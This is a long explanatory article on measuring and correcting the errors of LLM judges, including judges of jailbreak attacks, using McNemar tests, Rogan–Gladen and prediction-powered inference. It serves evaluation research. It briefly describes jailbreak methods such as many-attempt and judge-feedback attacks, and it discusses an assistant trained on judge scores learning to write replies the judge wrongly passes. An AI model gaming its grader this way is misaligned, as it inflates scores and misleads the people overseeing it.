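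Changing the judges' thresholds didn't solve the problem. The researchers measured how often a judge scored a harmful output higher than a harmless one, which would happen half the time by chance. A judge called JailJudge did so between 48% and 64% of the time on Llama's outputs, depending on the attack.

The study's main limitation is that people labelled only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. Most attacks fail, so labelling everything would have meant paying people to read a great many plain refusals. But leaving out the refusals makes the sample much harder to judge than a model's ordinary output. A judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would call every output in the balanced set harmful and score 50%, even if both judges recognised refusals perfectly.

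Suppose 1,000 attacks produce 900 plain refusals and 100 outputs that a judge flags, but only 50 of the 100 are really harmful. The judge is 95% accurate, but its flags give an attack success rate of 10% when the true rate is 5%. The study shows that a judge's flags can be unreliable, which matters because the success rate is calculated from them. It doesn't show that judges are useless on ordinary output.

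False alarms especially inflate the success rates of attacks that make many attempts. One of the five methods makes up to 10,000 attempts at a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless output in 1,000 would raise about ten false alarms in 10,000 attempts. In one of the study's comparisons, this method looked like the most effective attack before the researchers adjusted for false alarms and the least effective afterwards. They couldn't adjust for harmful outputs that StrongREJECT had missed, because nobody had labelled those.

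ReliableBench, one of two data sets the researchers released, contains the 41 of the original 100 requests on which the judges were most accurate. The judges' average accuracy is 70% on these requests, compared with less than 60% on all 100. Part of the gain is probably luck, because the researchers chose the requests using the same judges' results. Restricting a benchmark to harms that are easy to judge makes its scores more trustworthy, but it may miss subtler harms.

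JudgeStressTest is a set of 971 outputs that at most one of the four judges assessed correctly. To check that these outputs were hard for judges in general, the researchers tested each judge on those that the other three got wrong. One judge was right on only 17% of them. If the judges' mistakes had been unrelated, that judge would have done about as well on these outputs as on any others.

### Are newer judges better?

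The four judges in the study were specialised models from 2024 or earlier, and current general-purpose models are probably much better at the task. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's toxicity test provides some evidence for this. Two widely used classifiers rated sentences 0.8 and 1.0 points less toxic than people did on a seven-point scale, while the LLM judges' average bias was only about 0.16 points in either direction. But the test used single sentences, none of which came from an attack on a model.

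Newer judges still do worse on harder items. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), judges assessed how well AI agents had used software tools, and a program calculated the correct grades. On one small model's outputs, GPT-5 matched the program's grades 87% of the time on easy tasks and 73% on hard ones. When the judge's prompt included the correct sequence of tool calls, the figures were 86% and 77%.

In the same results, four of the six general-purpose judges did slightly worse on the easy tasks when they had the correct answer. On the hard tasks, all six did better with it, by 3 to 8 points. A team that tested only on easy tasks might have left the correct answer out of its prompt and missed the improvement on hard ones.

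Asking several judges to vote may not help with hard items, because judges often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with Jev, a cheaper and faster alternative. On all seven data sets with graded scores, the judges agreed with each other more than with the reference labels. When the researchers examined 84 of Jev's confident errors, the median grade of three LLM judges matched Jev's in at least 82, though some of these may be errors in the labels. In the *Coin Flip* study, too, the judges were almost unanimous about the outputs for several requests but consistently disagreed with people.

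### When to test a judge again

A test result applies to a particular judge, prompt and rubric, and to outputs like those in the test. If any of these changes, the team has to decide which parts of its earlier work are still useful:

| What has changed | What the team can reuse | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge model, version or prompt** | All the items and labels | Run the new judge on the same items and compare the verdicts one by one |
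| **Target model** | The truth set, to check that nothing has broken | Label a random sample of the new model's outputs |
| **Rubric** | The items, but not necessarily their labels | Recheck the labels, then run the judge again |
| **Training, where the target model learns from the judge's scores** | The truth set, to check that nothing has broken | Label new outputs at intervals during training and again at the end |

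A new judge can be about as accurate as the old one and still change the results. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests, switching from one model to another changed by up to 56 percentage points the share of errors that came from passing answers that should have failed.

Even a small change to the prompt can shift a judge's ratings. When the same researchers asked for toxicity ratings from −3 to 3, the judges' ratings were 0.31 points too high on average, after conversion to a seven-point scale. The judges may have treated 0 as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the scale.

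A new target model is easy to overlook, because the judge gives exactly the same verdicts on the old truth set as before. In *AgentJudgeBench*, five judges agreed with the program 3 to 5 points more often on one model's easy tasks than on another's. (Such differences also cause trouble when a team tries to correct the scores of two models for the judge's errors.)

Training against a judge needs the most caution. If a company rewards its assistant whenever the judge passes a reply, the assistant may learn to write better replies, or it may learn to write replies that the judge wrongly passes. The judge's scores rise either way. Error rates measured before the training won't show which happened, because the assistant may now write more of the replies that the judge gets wrong.

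In the *Coin Flip* study, one attack used a judge's feedback to improve its prompts. People didn't consistently find the outputs more harmful as the attack continued. JailJudge was also worse at distinguishing harmful from harmless outputs for this attack than for a similar one without the feedback (48% compared with 64%). Using a judge's scores to pick the best of many outputs, prompts or models can have the same effect, even without training.

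### Comparing two versions of a judge

Suppose the provider releases a new version of the judge, and the team runs the old and new versions on the same 100 items from its golden set. The old version gets 90 right and the new one gets 84. The two versions give the same verdict on 90 items, so those items can't show which version is better. Of the other ten, only the old version is right on eight, and only the new one is right on two.

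If the two versions were equally good, each of the ten changes would be as likely to be an improvement as a mistake, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2, in either direction, is

p = 2 × (1 + 10 + 45) / 2¹⁰ = 112 / 1,024 ≈ 0.11

The numbers in brackets count the ways in which none, one or two of ten tosses can come up heads. This calculation is the exact McNemar test. A result of 0.11 means that two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven about 11% of the time, so the team can't be confident that the new version is worse. It also can't conclude that the versions are equally good.

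The net loss of six items isn't enough to calculate this, because the result depends on how many verdicts changed in each direction:

| Newly wrong | Newly right | Net loss | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 14 | 6 | 0.39 |

Some verdicts may also change because the judge is inconsistent. Running the old version twice shows how many changes to expect without an update.

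The team should also read the ten items and check which way the errors go. Suppose 50 of the 100 items are conversations where the assistant didn't abandon a correct answer, and the new version wrongly flags eight of these that the old version cleared. If the two items it improved on are among the other 50, its false-alarm rate has risen by 16 percentage points. An assistant that never gives in would then get a much worse score than before. If all eight mistakes involve the same kind of apology, adding a sentence to the judge's prompt may fix them, though the team would need new items to confirm that.

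If the items have nothing obvious in common, the team can label more items. With 200 items and the same proportions, 16 would be newly wrong and 4 newly right, and the p-value would be about 0.01.

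## How can human labels correct the score an evaluation reports?

A team that knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake can use the judge's score to estimate the true one. Suppose a judge passes 600 of 1,000 answers from an assistant. People have also graded 200 other answers, drawn at random from the same assistant's output, and found 100 correct and 100 incorrect. The judge passes 90 of the correct answers and 30 of the incorrect ones, so with "correct" as the positive class, its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.7.

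### Working backwards from the raw score

An answer can pass because it is correct and the judge recognises that, or because it is incorrect and the judge misses the mistake. If θ is the assistant's true accuracy, the raw score to expect is

expected raw score = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives the same formula as for the rate of abandoned answers, with Youden's J now equal to 0.6:

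expected raw score = (1 − specificity) + J × θ

This judge would give 30% to an assistant that gets everything wrong and 90% to one that gets everything right. Its scores are too high for assistants with a true accuracy below 75% and too low for those above that.

Solving the equation for θ gives the correction:

corrected score = (raw score + specificity − 1) / J

For a raw score of 0.60, the corrected score is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.50. The assistant probably answers about half of the questions correctly.

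Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges in their 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML.

The formula can give impossible scores. It would correct a raw score of 0.25 to −0.08, which Lee and colleagues' software reports as 0. A raw score slightly below 0.30 could be due to chance, but one far below it would mean that the judge's error rates on the labelled answers don't apply to the new ones. If J is 0, the formula divides by zero and can't give an estimate. This happens when a judge ignores the content, so its verdicts contain no information about the answers.

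### How precise the corrected score is

The corrected score is uncertain because the team has only a sample of the assistant's answers and has only estimated the judge's error rates. The standard error combines both:

standard error = (1 / J) × √[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ]

Here p is the raw score and n is the number of answers that only the judge has graded. The judge's specificity is q₀, estimated from m₀ incorrect answers, and its sensitivity is q₁, estimated from m₁ correct ones.

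In the example, the three terms under the root are 0.00024, 0.000525 and 0.000225. The standard error is 0.052, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.60. More than half of the uncertainty comes from the specificity. Having the judge grade a million more answers would only narrow the interval to 0.41 to 0.59.

A team that ignored the judge's errors would calculate an interval of 0.57 to 0.63 from the 600 passes. That interval looks much more precise but excludes the true value. Lee and colleagues simulated this judge with 1,000 test answers and 200 labels, 10,000 times at each of 21 levels of true accuracy. At all but a few levels, the uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true accuracy. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, which is the intended rate.

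Their interval also adjusts for small samples by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts for each error rate. If a judge correctly fails all 20 of the incorrect answers that people have labelled, the simple formula gives a specificity of exactly 1, with no uncertainty, while the adjusted formula gives 21 out of 22. With 100 labels per class, the adjustment makes little difference, and the interval in the example becomes 0.39 to 0.60.

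Lee and colleagues also tried the method on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' responses. GPT-4.1 mini judged the same pairs, and they used 10% of the human votes to correct its verdicts. For six older models, the correction removed most of the bias in the judged win rates. The 95% intervals contained the true rate between 95% and 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

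### How many labels the correction needs

Lee and colleagues estimate that an interval narrower than 0.1 takes about 200 labelled answers, assuming a judge with the same error rates as in the example, a raw score of 0.3 and unlimited test answers. This estimate seems too low. With 200 labels split evenly between the two classes, their published code gives a width of about 0.13, and getting below 0.1 takes about 180 labels per class.

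A raw score of 0.3 needs unusually few labels for a narrow interval, because with this judge it corrects to a true accuracy of 0, and the interval is cut off at 0. For a raw score of 0.60, an interval narrower than 0.1 takes about 325 labels per class, or 650 in all.

The team can get a shorter interval from the same number of labels by dividing them unevenly. Lee and colleagues' rule for a fairly accurate judge is

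m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[ (1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity) ]

If the raw score is low, most answers are probably wrong, so the judge's mistakes on wrong answers affect the score more and the team should label more of them. With a raw score of 0.3, the rule allocates 160 labels to incorrect answers and 40 to correct ones, which reduces the width from 0.13 to 0.11. With a raw score of 0.6, it allocates 107 and 93, and the improvement is negligible. The team first labels about ten answers of each class to get rough error rates for the rule.

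Nobody knows which answers are incorrect until someone grades them. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, finding 100 incorrect answers means grading about 1,000. Those 1,000 labels would give the accuracy to within about two points without a judge.

The team can't avoid this by labelling mainly answers that the judge failed. The sample would then contain too few of the wrong answers that the judge passed, so the judge's specificity would look too high.

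Low failure rates are especially hard to estimate. Suppose a model gives an unacceptable answer 2% of the time, and the judge passes 97% of acceptable answers (its sensitivity) and catches 90% of unacceptable ones. The judge will fail about 4.7% of the answers, and most of these will be false alarms. If the team estimates the sensitivity from 100 acceptable answers, the corrected failure rate will be 2% give or take 3.8 points, so the team can't show that it is below 5%. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies how to certify that a failure rate is below a safety threshold, and warns that a judge's errors can invalidate the statistical guarantee.

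### When the judge isn't worth using

The team in the example would have got a narrower interval by ignoring the judge. Its 200 labelled answers were a random sample, and half of them were correct, so the labels alone give an ordinary 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.57. Combining them with 1,000 verdicts from the judge gave an interval of 0.40 to 0.60.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than human labels alone, assuming unlimited test answers. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85, and the true accuracy must not be too close to 0% or 100%. The true accuracy must be between roughly 17% and 83% for a judge with 0.90 on both measures, and between 6% and 94% for a judge with 0.95.

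### Why a truth set can't supply the error rates

Taking the judge's error rates from a truth set instead of a random sample can leave a wrong score almost uncorrected. Suppose the evaluation reports 0.60, the true accuracy is 0.50, and the judge is right on 98% of both the correct and the incorrect answers in the truth set. The formula gives (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.96 = 0.604, so the corrected score is still about 0.60. If the judge got every item in the truth set right, the correction would not change the score at all.

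The result would also look precise, with an interval of about 0.57 to 0.64 if there were 100 clear items per class. The arithmetic is right, but it uses error rates for clear answers, and the judge makes most of its mistakes on unclear ones.

A stress set causes the opposite problem. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.60 on items chosen because judges get them wrong, the corrected score would be (0.60 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.20 = 1, and the team would report that the assistant makes no mistakes. The judge's error rates have to come from a calibration sample.

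### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians have developed another correction that doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity at all. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the human labels and uses the judge's verdicts to improve on them. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, introduced a version that decides how much weight the judge deserves. For an average such as an accuracy, it works like this:

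1. People grade 200 randomly chosen answers and find that 50% are correct.
2. The judge grades the same 200 and passes 60%.
3. The judge grades the other 1,000 answers and passes, say, 64%.
4. Since the judge was 4 points more generous to the 1,000 answers, they are probably a little better than the 200, by the luck of the draw.
5. The team adds a fraction of those 4 points to the human figure of 50%.

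As a formula,

corrected score = human score on the labelled answers + λ × (judge's score on the unlabelled answers − judge's score on the labelled answers)

where λ (lambda) is the fraction. A judge that is too generous is equally generous to both groups, on average, so its generosity cancels out in the subtraction.

The team chooses λ by measuring how well the judge's verdicts predict whether an answer is correct. In the labelled set, 90 of the 120 answers that the judge passed were correct (75%), as were 10 of the 80 that it failed (12.5%). An answer that the judge passes is therefore 62.5 percentage points more likely to be correct than one that it fails. The best λ is this difference, 0.625, multiplied by the unlabelled share of all the answers (1,000 out of 1,200), which gives about 0.52.

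If λ is 0, the team ignores the judge, and if it is 1, the method is the original PPI. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that setting λ to 1/J gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator. All four methods can therefore go in one table:

| Method | λ | 95% interval if the judge passes 600 of the 1,000 | Estimate if it passes 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human labels only** | 0 | 43.1% to 56.9% | 50% |
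| **PPI++** | 0.52 | 44.3% to 55.7% | 52% |
| **Original PPI** | 1 | 43.2% to 56.8% | 54% |
| **Rogan–Gladen** | 1.67 | 39.7% to 60.3% | 57% |

The Rogan–Gladen estimator does worst here because it overcorrects for a difference that is mostly chance. PPI++ does best, though not by much. Its estimate is as precise as one from about 290 human labels alone, so the judge's 1,000 verdicts are worth about 90 extra labels. Even with unlimited verdicts from this judge, the 200 human labels could never be worth more than 320. With a judge whose sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, they could be worth more than 1,000. Using a better judge can therefore save far more labelling than collecting more verdicts from a mediocre one.

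According to the review *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), PPI's main strength is that it stays valid even when the predictions are poor. PPI++ also guarantees, at least in large samples, that using the predictions won't make the estimate less precise than ignoring them would. With only 20 or 30 labels, λ is a rough estimate.

PPI also works for graded scores. To estimate an average on a scale of 1 to 10, the original version measures the judge's signed bias on the labelled items and subtracts it from the judge's average score. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to search engines, where people label individual documents but the score is for each query's whole list of results.

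Both kinds of correction treat the human labels as the truth, so mistakes in the labels carry over into the corrected score.

### Comparing the two corrections

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods in theory, simulations and real data. The paper proves that, in large samples with randomly selected labelled items, the original PPI is always at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen, and that for pass-or-fail grades no standard method can be more precise than PPI++ with the best λ.

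Their simulations had 2,000 answers, of which people labelled 1%, 5% or 10%. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from the original PPI. For a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of only 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ ones. With 20 labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimates were also noticeably biased, because the sample might include only about three answers of the rarer class.

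For the real data, Chen and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with 414 to 494 votes for each comparison. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges. The researchers pretended to know only a random 10% of the votes, estimated Claude's win rate and repeated this with 1,000 different random selections:

| Method | Average width of the 90% interval | How often it contained the true win rate |
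|---|---|---|
| **PPI++** | 0.27 to 0.30 | About 90% |
| **Original PPI** | 0.35 to 0.44 | Slightly more than 90% |
| **Rogan–Gladen** | 0.76 to 0.96 | 100% |

An interval 0.96 wide contains almost every possible win rate, so it tells us little even if it contains the true one 100% of the time. The uncorrected scores had a different and much worse problem, because their intervals never contained the true win rate in three of the six combinations of judge and opponent.

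The judges predicted these votes poorly, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46, partly because people's preferences vary. By the ordinary formula, the 41 to 49 human votes in each test alone would give an interval about 0.25 wide, so the judges seem to have added nothing useful, even with the best method. PPI++ did keep the weak judges from misleading the researchers.

A summary of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* for general readers describes the PPI approach as "often, though not always" more reliable for the same number of labels. The main exception is when the labelled answers aren't a random sample of the ones in the evaluation.

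Suppose the 200 labelled answers came from an older assistant that was right 80% of the time. The judge, with the same error rates as before, would have passed 78% of them. A new assistant with a true accuracy of 50% then gets a raw score of 60%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 50%, but the original PPI adds the 2-point difference between 80% and 78% to the raw score and gives 62%. PPI++ is further off, at about 72%, because it starts from the old assistant's 80%.

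This is what Lee and colleagues mean when they call their method robust to distribution shift. They confirmed it in simulations that kept the share of correct answers at 50% in the test set but varied it from 25% to 75% in the labelled set. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimator remained unbiased.

The claim depends on the judge passing the same share of correct answers, and the same share of incorrect answers, in both sets. Only the mix of correct and incorrect answers may change. If the new assistant's wrong answers are more persuasive and the judge's specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.6, the raw score will be 65% and the "corrected" score 58%, although the true accuracy is still 50%.

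Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's verdicts may also depend on features such as an answer's length. They suggest estimating error rates separately for short and long answers, correcting each group's score and combining the results. This helps only with differences the team has thought of, and it leaves fewer labels for each group.

### What happens when the judge is weak

Fiedler found that a low Youden's J is a good warning that a corrected score may be untrustworthy. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by J, so a smaller J magnifies random errors in the raw score and the error rates. PPI++ gives a weak judge less weight and relies more on the human labels.

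The difference is easy to see for an assistant with a true accuracy of 50%, using 1,000 verdicts, 200 labels and a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal:

| Sensitivity and specificity | J | Rogan–Gladen margin of error | PPI++ margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.8 | ±6.5 points | ±4.7 points |
| 0.80 | 0.6 | ±10.6 points | ±5.8 points |
| 0.70 | 0.4 | ±17.7 points | ±6.5 points |
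| 0.60 | 0.2 | ±37.3 points | ±6.8 points |

Human labels alone would give ±6.9 points in every row. In this example, the Rogan–Gladen correction is worth using only with the best of the four judges, and even there PPI++ is better.

### Comparing two models with the same error rates

If a judge's error rates are the same for every target model, a team can measure them once and use the Rogan–Gladen estimator to correct each new model's score without more labels. PPI++ generally needs labelled answers from every model. Because teams release new versions often, the Rogan–Gladen estimator could save them a lot of labelling.

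When a team corrects two models' scores with the same error rates and subtracts one from the other, the formula becomes very simple:

corrected difference = raw difference / J

In the example from Lee and colleagues, the judge shrank a 40-point gap to 24 points, and dividing 24 by 0.6 recovers the 40. But dividing by a positive number can't change the sign of a difference, so if the judge ranks two models in the wrong order, the correction will keep that order and make the gap look bigger.

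Fiedler found a case of this using MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions and wrote out their reasoning. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw the reasoning without the final letter and decided whether it led to the right answer. Since the benchmark has an answer key, Fiedler knew each model's true accuracy.

A random third of the questions served as the labelled set. For the shared correction, the error rates came only from Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were a company's existing model and Gemma a new one without labels. On the biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. These are the estimated differences, in points, with 95% intervals:

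| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Raw scores** | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| **Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates** | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| **Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates** | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| **PPI++, separate labels** | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

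Gemma was already behind in the raw scores, and the shared correction made its apparent deficit two or three times as large. The judges rejected Gemma's correct answers much more often than Qwen's. One judge, Mistral Large, passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, so it could hardly distinguish Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones.

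Measuring the error rates separately for each model used twice as many labels and produced intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ used the same number of labels as the shared correction, divided between the two models. It correctly put Gemma ahead but made its lead about three times too large. This error may be partly due to chance, because Fiedler used a single random split of the questions, and with judges this weak PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labelled third.

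Anyone who measured J for both models on the biology questions would have seen the difference. The maths results were more worrying, because the differences in J between the two models were small enough to be chance. The judges had a J between 0.40 and 0.67. The models were almost equally accurate, with Gemma ahead by 0.3 points, but the shared correction put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ put it behind by less than one point, with intervals that included the true difference.

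The gap between two models' raw scores can also be right by accident. On law questions, Mistral Large's raw scores as judge put Gemma ahead by 2.5 points, close to the true gap of 2.6, but only because it had greatly overestimated both models by similar amounts.

In Fiedler's simulations, one model was 5 points more accurate than the other, and the judge had a J of 0.3 for the weaker model. When its J for the stronger model was 0.6, the shared correction was more biased than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true difference less often.

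Fiedler therefore recommends measuring sensitivity, specificity and J separately for each model before sharing error rates, and publishing them with confidence intervals. A report should also state whether its scores are raw or corrected and whether the models shared a labelled set. If J is low or differs between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the method that gives the nicest result. Checking J requires labelled outputs from every model, so sharing error rates then saves much less labelling. The saving comes mainly in later evaluations, if the error rates turn out to be stable.

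### Judges that accept almost everything

Low values of J are common when a judge has to find subtle mistakes. *Beyond Consensus* measured this with 366 faulty Python programs written by school students. Fourteen LLMs wrote feedback to help the students fix their programs, and the same 14 then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models. Labelling five of those sets took about 200 hours.

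Most of the judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so their raw agreement with people still looked high. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of the invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted the smallest share of the valid feedback, 83.8%.

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 has a J of 0.21, so the difference it measures between models is much smaller than the real one. According to the human labels, 95.4% of Claude 3 Opus's feedback was valid, compared with 86.5% of GPT-4's. This judge would shrink that gap from about nine points to two.

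The researchers first tried combining the judges' votes. The worst estimate by a single judge for any model was 17.6 points away from the human figure. A majority vote reduced the largest error only to 14.8 points, partly because almost 10% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable. After the researchers repaired many of those verdicts, the largest error fell to 4.8 points. A "minority veto", which rejects feedback if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid, reduced it to 2.8 points. But the researchers used the human labels to choose the threshold of four, so the veto might not work as well on other data.

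They then tried a correction based on the same equation as Rogan–Gladen. Each of the 14 judges had graded each of the 14 models, which gave 196 pass rates. The researchers assumed that each model had a true share of valid feedback and that each judge had one sensitivity and one specificity across all models, which made 42 unknowns. They used a program to find the values that best predicted the 196 pass rates, with a penalty for straying from what the human labels had established.

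Without human labels, this regression was off by as much as 15.8 points, because it could not detect that all the judges were too generous. With labels for one model's feedback, it did about as well as the minority veto. With labels for five models, its maximum error was 1.2 points.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds. When five of the six labelled models are used for fitting, only one is left for testing, so each "maximum" is a single model's error. The researchers averaged these errors over the six possible choices of test model. Apart from GPT-4, the models were also very similar, so guessing that the sixth was as good as the average of the other five would have been off by 2.3 points on average. The regression roughly halves that error, but it needs full human labels for five models and verdicts from 14 judges.

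The regression also relies on each judge having the same error rates for every model, the assumption that failed in Fiedler's biology test. The researchers call it a strong assumption and say a judge's ability to catch a mistake might depend on the kind of mistake or on which model made it.

Most of the judges in the study are now old, but newer work shows that a careless prompt can also make a judge too generous. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the judged answers fixed and changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" among the graded examples in the judge's prompt. When most of the examples were acceptances, the measured accuracy rose by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another, but the judge's agreement with people didn't improve. An equal excess of rejections didn't make the judge too strict.

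The study recommends balancing the examples and averaging the results over at least four different selections of them. Balancing removed the inflation, but the judge remained unreliable on individual answers, so the team would still need human labels.

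## What if the experts disagree, or the reference labels are wrong?

Tests of a judge and corrections to its score both rely on human labels. But people make labelling mistakes, and informed people disagree on some questions. A team should handle a disputed label according to the cause of the dispute.

### Carelessness, ambiguity and real disagreement

Sometimes a labeller was careless. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to separate such errors from valid differences of opinion. Their annotators first explained each label they gave, then judged whether the labels and explanations were valid. Suppose a labeller marks a conversation "abandoned" and explains that the assistant's final answer was Sydney, when it was Canberra. The explanation is false, so the label is an error. The team should correct it and recheck some of that person's other labels.

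An ambiguous rubric can make careful people disagree. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners scored the same answer to a Thai bar exam question 1, 7 and 8. The answer reached an acceptable conclusion but didn't name Section 1023/1, the provision that decides the case. The examiner who gave it 1 did so because of this omission, while the one who gave it 7 thought the provision was implicit in the reasoning.

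Three language models gave the answer 5.5, 5.5 and 6. These scores look accurate because the examiners' average was 5.3, but no examiner gave a score between 1 and 7. The remedy is a rule that states whether an answer must name the provision.

People may also understand the rubric the same way and still disagree. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 chatbot responses about mental health. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, probably because they tolerated different levels of risk and had different views on how directive a chatbot should be. In interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent clinical approach that explained their ratings. A team that puts responses like these in its golden set should keep each expert's label alongside any average.

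When labellers disagree about an item, a team can often find out why by proposing a rule that would settle it. If the labellers accept the rule and then agree on the label, the rubric was ambiguous. If some of them think the rule is wrong, they disagree about the question itself.

### How wrong labels distort a judge's score

Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time, and so are the labels, and their mistakes are independent. If there are only two possible grades, the judge agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong:

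0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

The judge therefore appears to be right only 90.5% of the time. It disagrees with 95 of the 1,000 labels, and about half of those 95 labels are wrong. A perfect judge would score only 95% against these labels.

As a judge gets better, a larger share of its apparent mistakes are errors in the labels. A judge that is right 99% of the time would disagree with 59 of the 1,000 labels, and about 50 of those 59 labels would be wrong.

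If the mistakes aren't independent, the apparent accuracy can be anywhere from 90%, when the judge and the labellers never make the same mistake, to 100%, when they always do. Shared mistakes also make wrong labels harder to find. With independent mistakes, rechecking every disagreement would uncover about 48 of the 50 wrong labels, but if the judge shared all of the labellers' mistakes, there would be no disagreements to recheck.

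Label errors do more damage when one class is rare. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are correct and 100 are incorrect, and the labellers get 5% of each group wrong. They will label 140 answers as incorrect, including 45 that are correct. A perfect judge fails only 95 of those 140, so its specificity appears to be 68%. If the team used that figure in the Rogan–Gladen formula, they would adjust an accurate score of 90% down to 86%.

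In this example, 45 of the 50 wrong labels are among the 140 answers labelled "incorrect", so a team with little time should recheck those 140 answers first.

### How common are wrong labels?

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked questions from 15 older benchmarks on which models already scored highly. They gave each question to several LLMs, then inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. If only the expected answer was wrong, they corrected it. If the question was contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete, they removed it. They call the revised benchmarks "platinum benchmarks", on which a reliable model should be able to score 100%.

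They removed 26 of 300 questions taken from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and corrected the answer to another. One of the removed questions describes ten cattle stalls and then refers to "the twenty stalls". Across the 14 text-only benchmarks, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions and corrected 26 answers, so bad questions were far more common than wrong answers. Reading comprehension was the worst of the text categories, largely because many questions were so open-ended that nobody could list all the acceptable answers.

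These counts are minimums, because the method misses any flawed question that every model answers in the expected way. *Jais 3* (2026), which introduces an Arabic language model, reports a similar audit of 15 Arabic benchmark sets. The audit removed 5.3% of 69,168 items, but the share ranged from 0.6% to 18.2% across sets, so a team can't assume a standard error rate for its own labels.

Benchmarks for testing judges have the same problem. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) examined 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, including JudgeBench and three others that people use to test judges. Land and Bikel had 114 models choose an answer to each item. Stronger models are normally more likely to choose the reference answer, so they looked for items where stronger models were less likely to choose it.

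GPT-5.4 combined the opinions of several strong models and judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had a wrong label. That figure could include mistakes that the models share, but some of the errors are obvious. One reference answer about business etiquette says that women in Japan are expected to take the lead in meetings.

Land and Bikel traced the errors to three main sources. Some benchmark designers had used automatic rules to decide which answer was better, and others had copied mistakes from older benchmarks. Some items had no single best answer.

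The wrong labels also helped Land and Bikel detect a suspicious model. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to score answers, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels, compared with 38% for similar models. A good judge should usually disagree with a wrong label, so the model's training data may have included the benchmark's labels, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

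The number of errors an audit finds also depends on how strict the auditor is. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) checked suspicious labels in a test set of people's preferences between chatbot replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 191 errors. Models from at least two of three companies agreed on 118 of them, and models from all three agreed on only 38.

Models are useful for finding labels that people should recheck, but only where there is a right answer. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* found that sending a person the items on which models disagreed worked well for questions with one correct answer, but for essays it worked worse than choosing items at random.

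Some labels will remain doubtful after an audit. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) mentions an audit of *Humanity's Last Exam* that sorted the questions into verified, revised and uncertain. A team can do the same with its golden set and report the judge's accuracy with and without the uncertain items.

### Giving the judge the right answer

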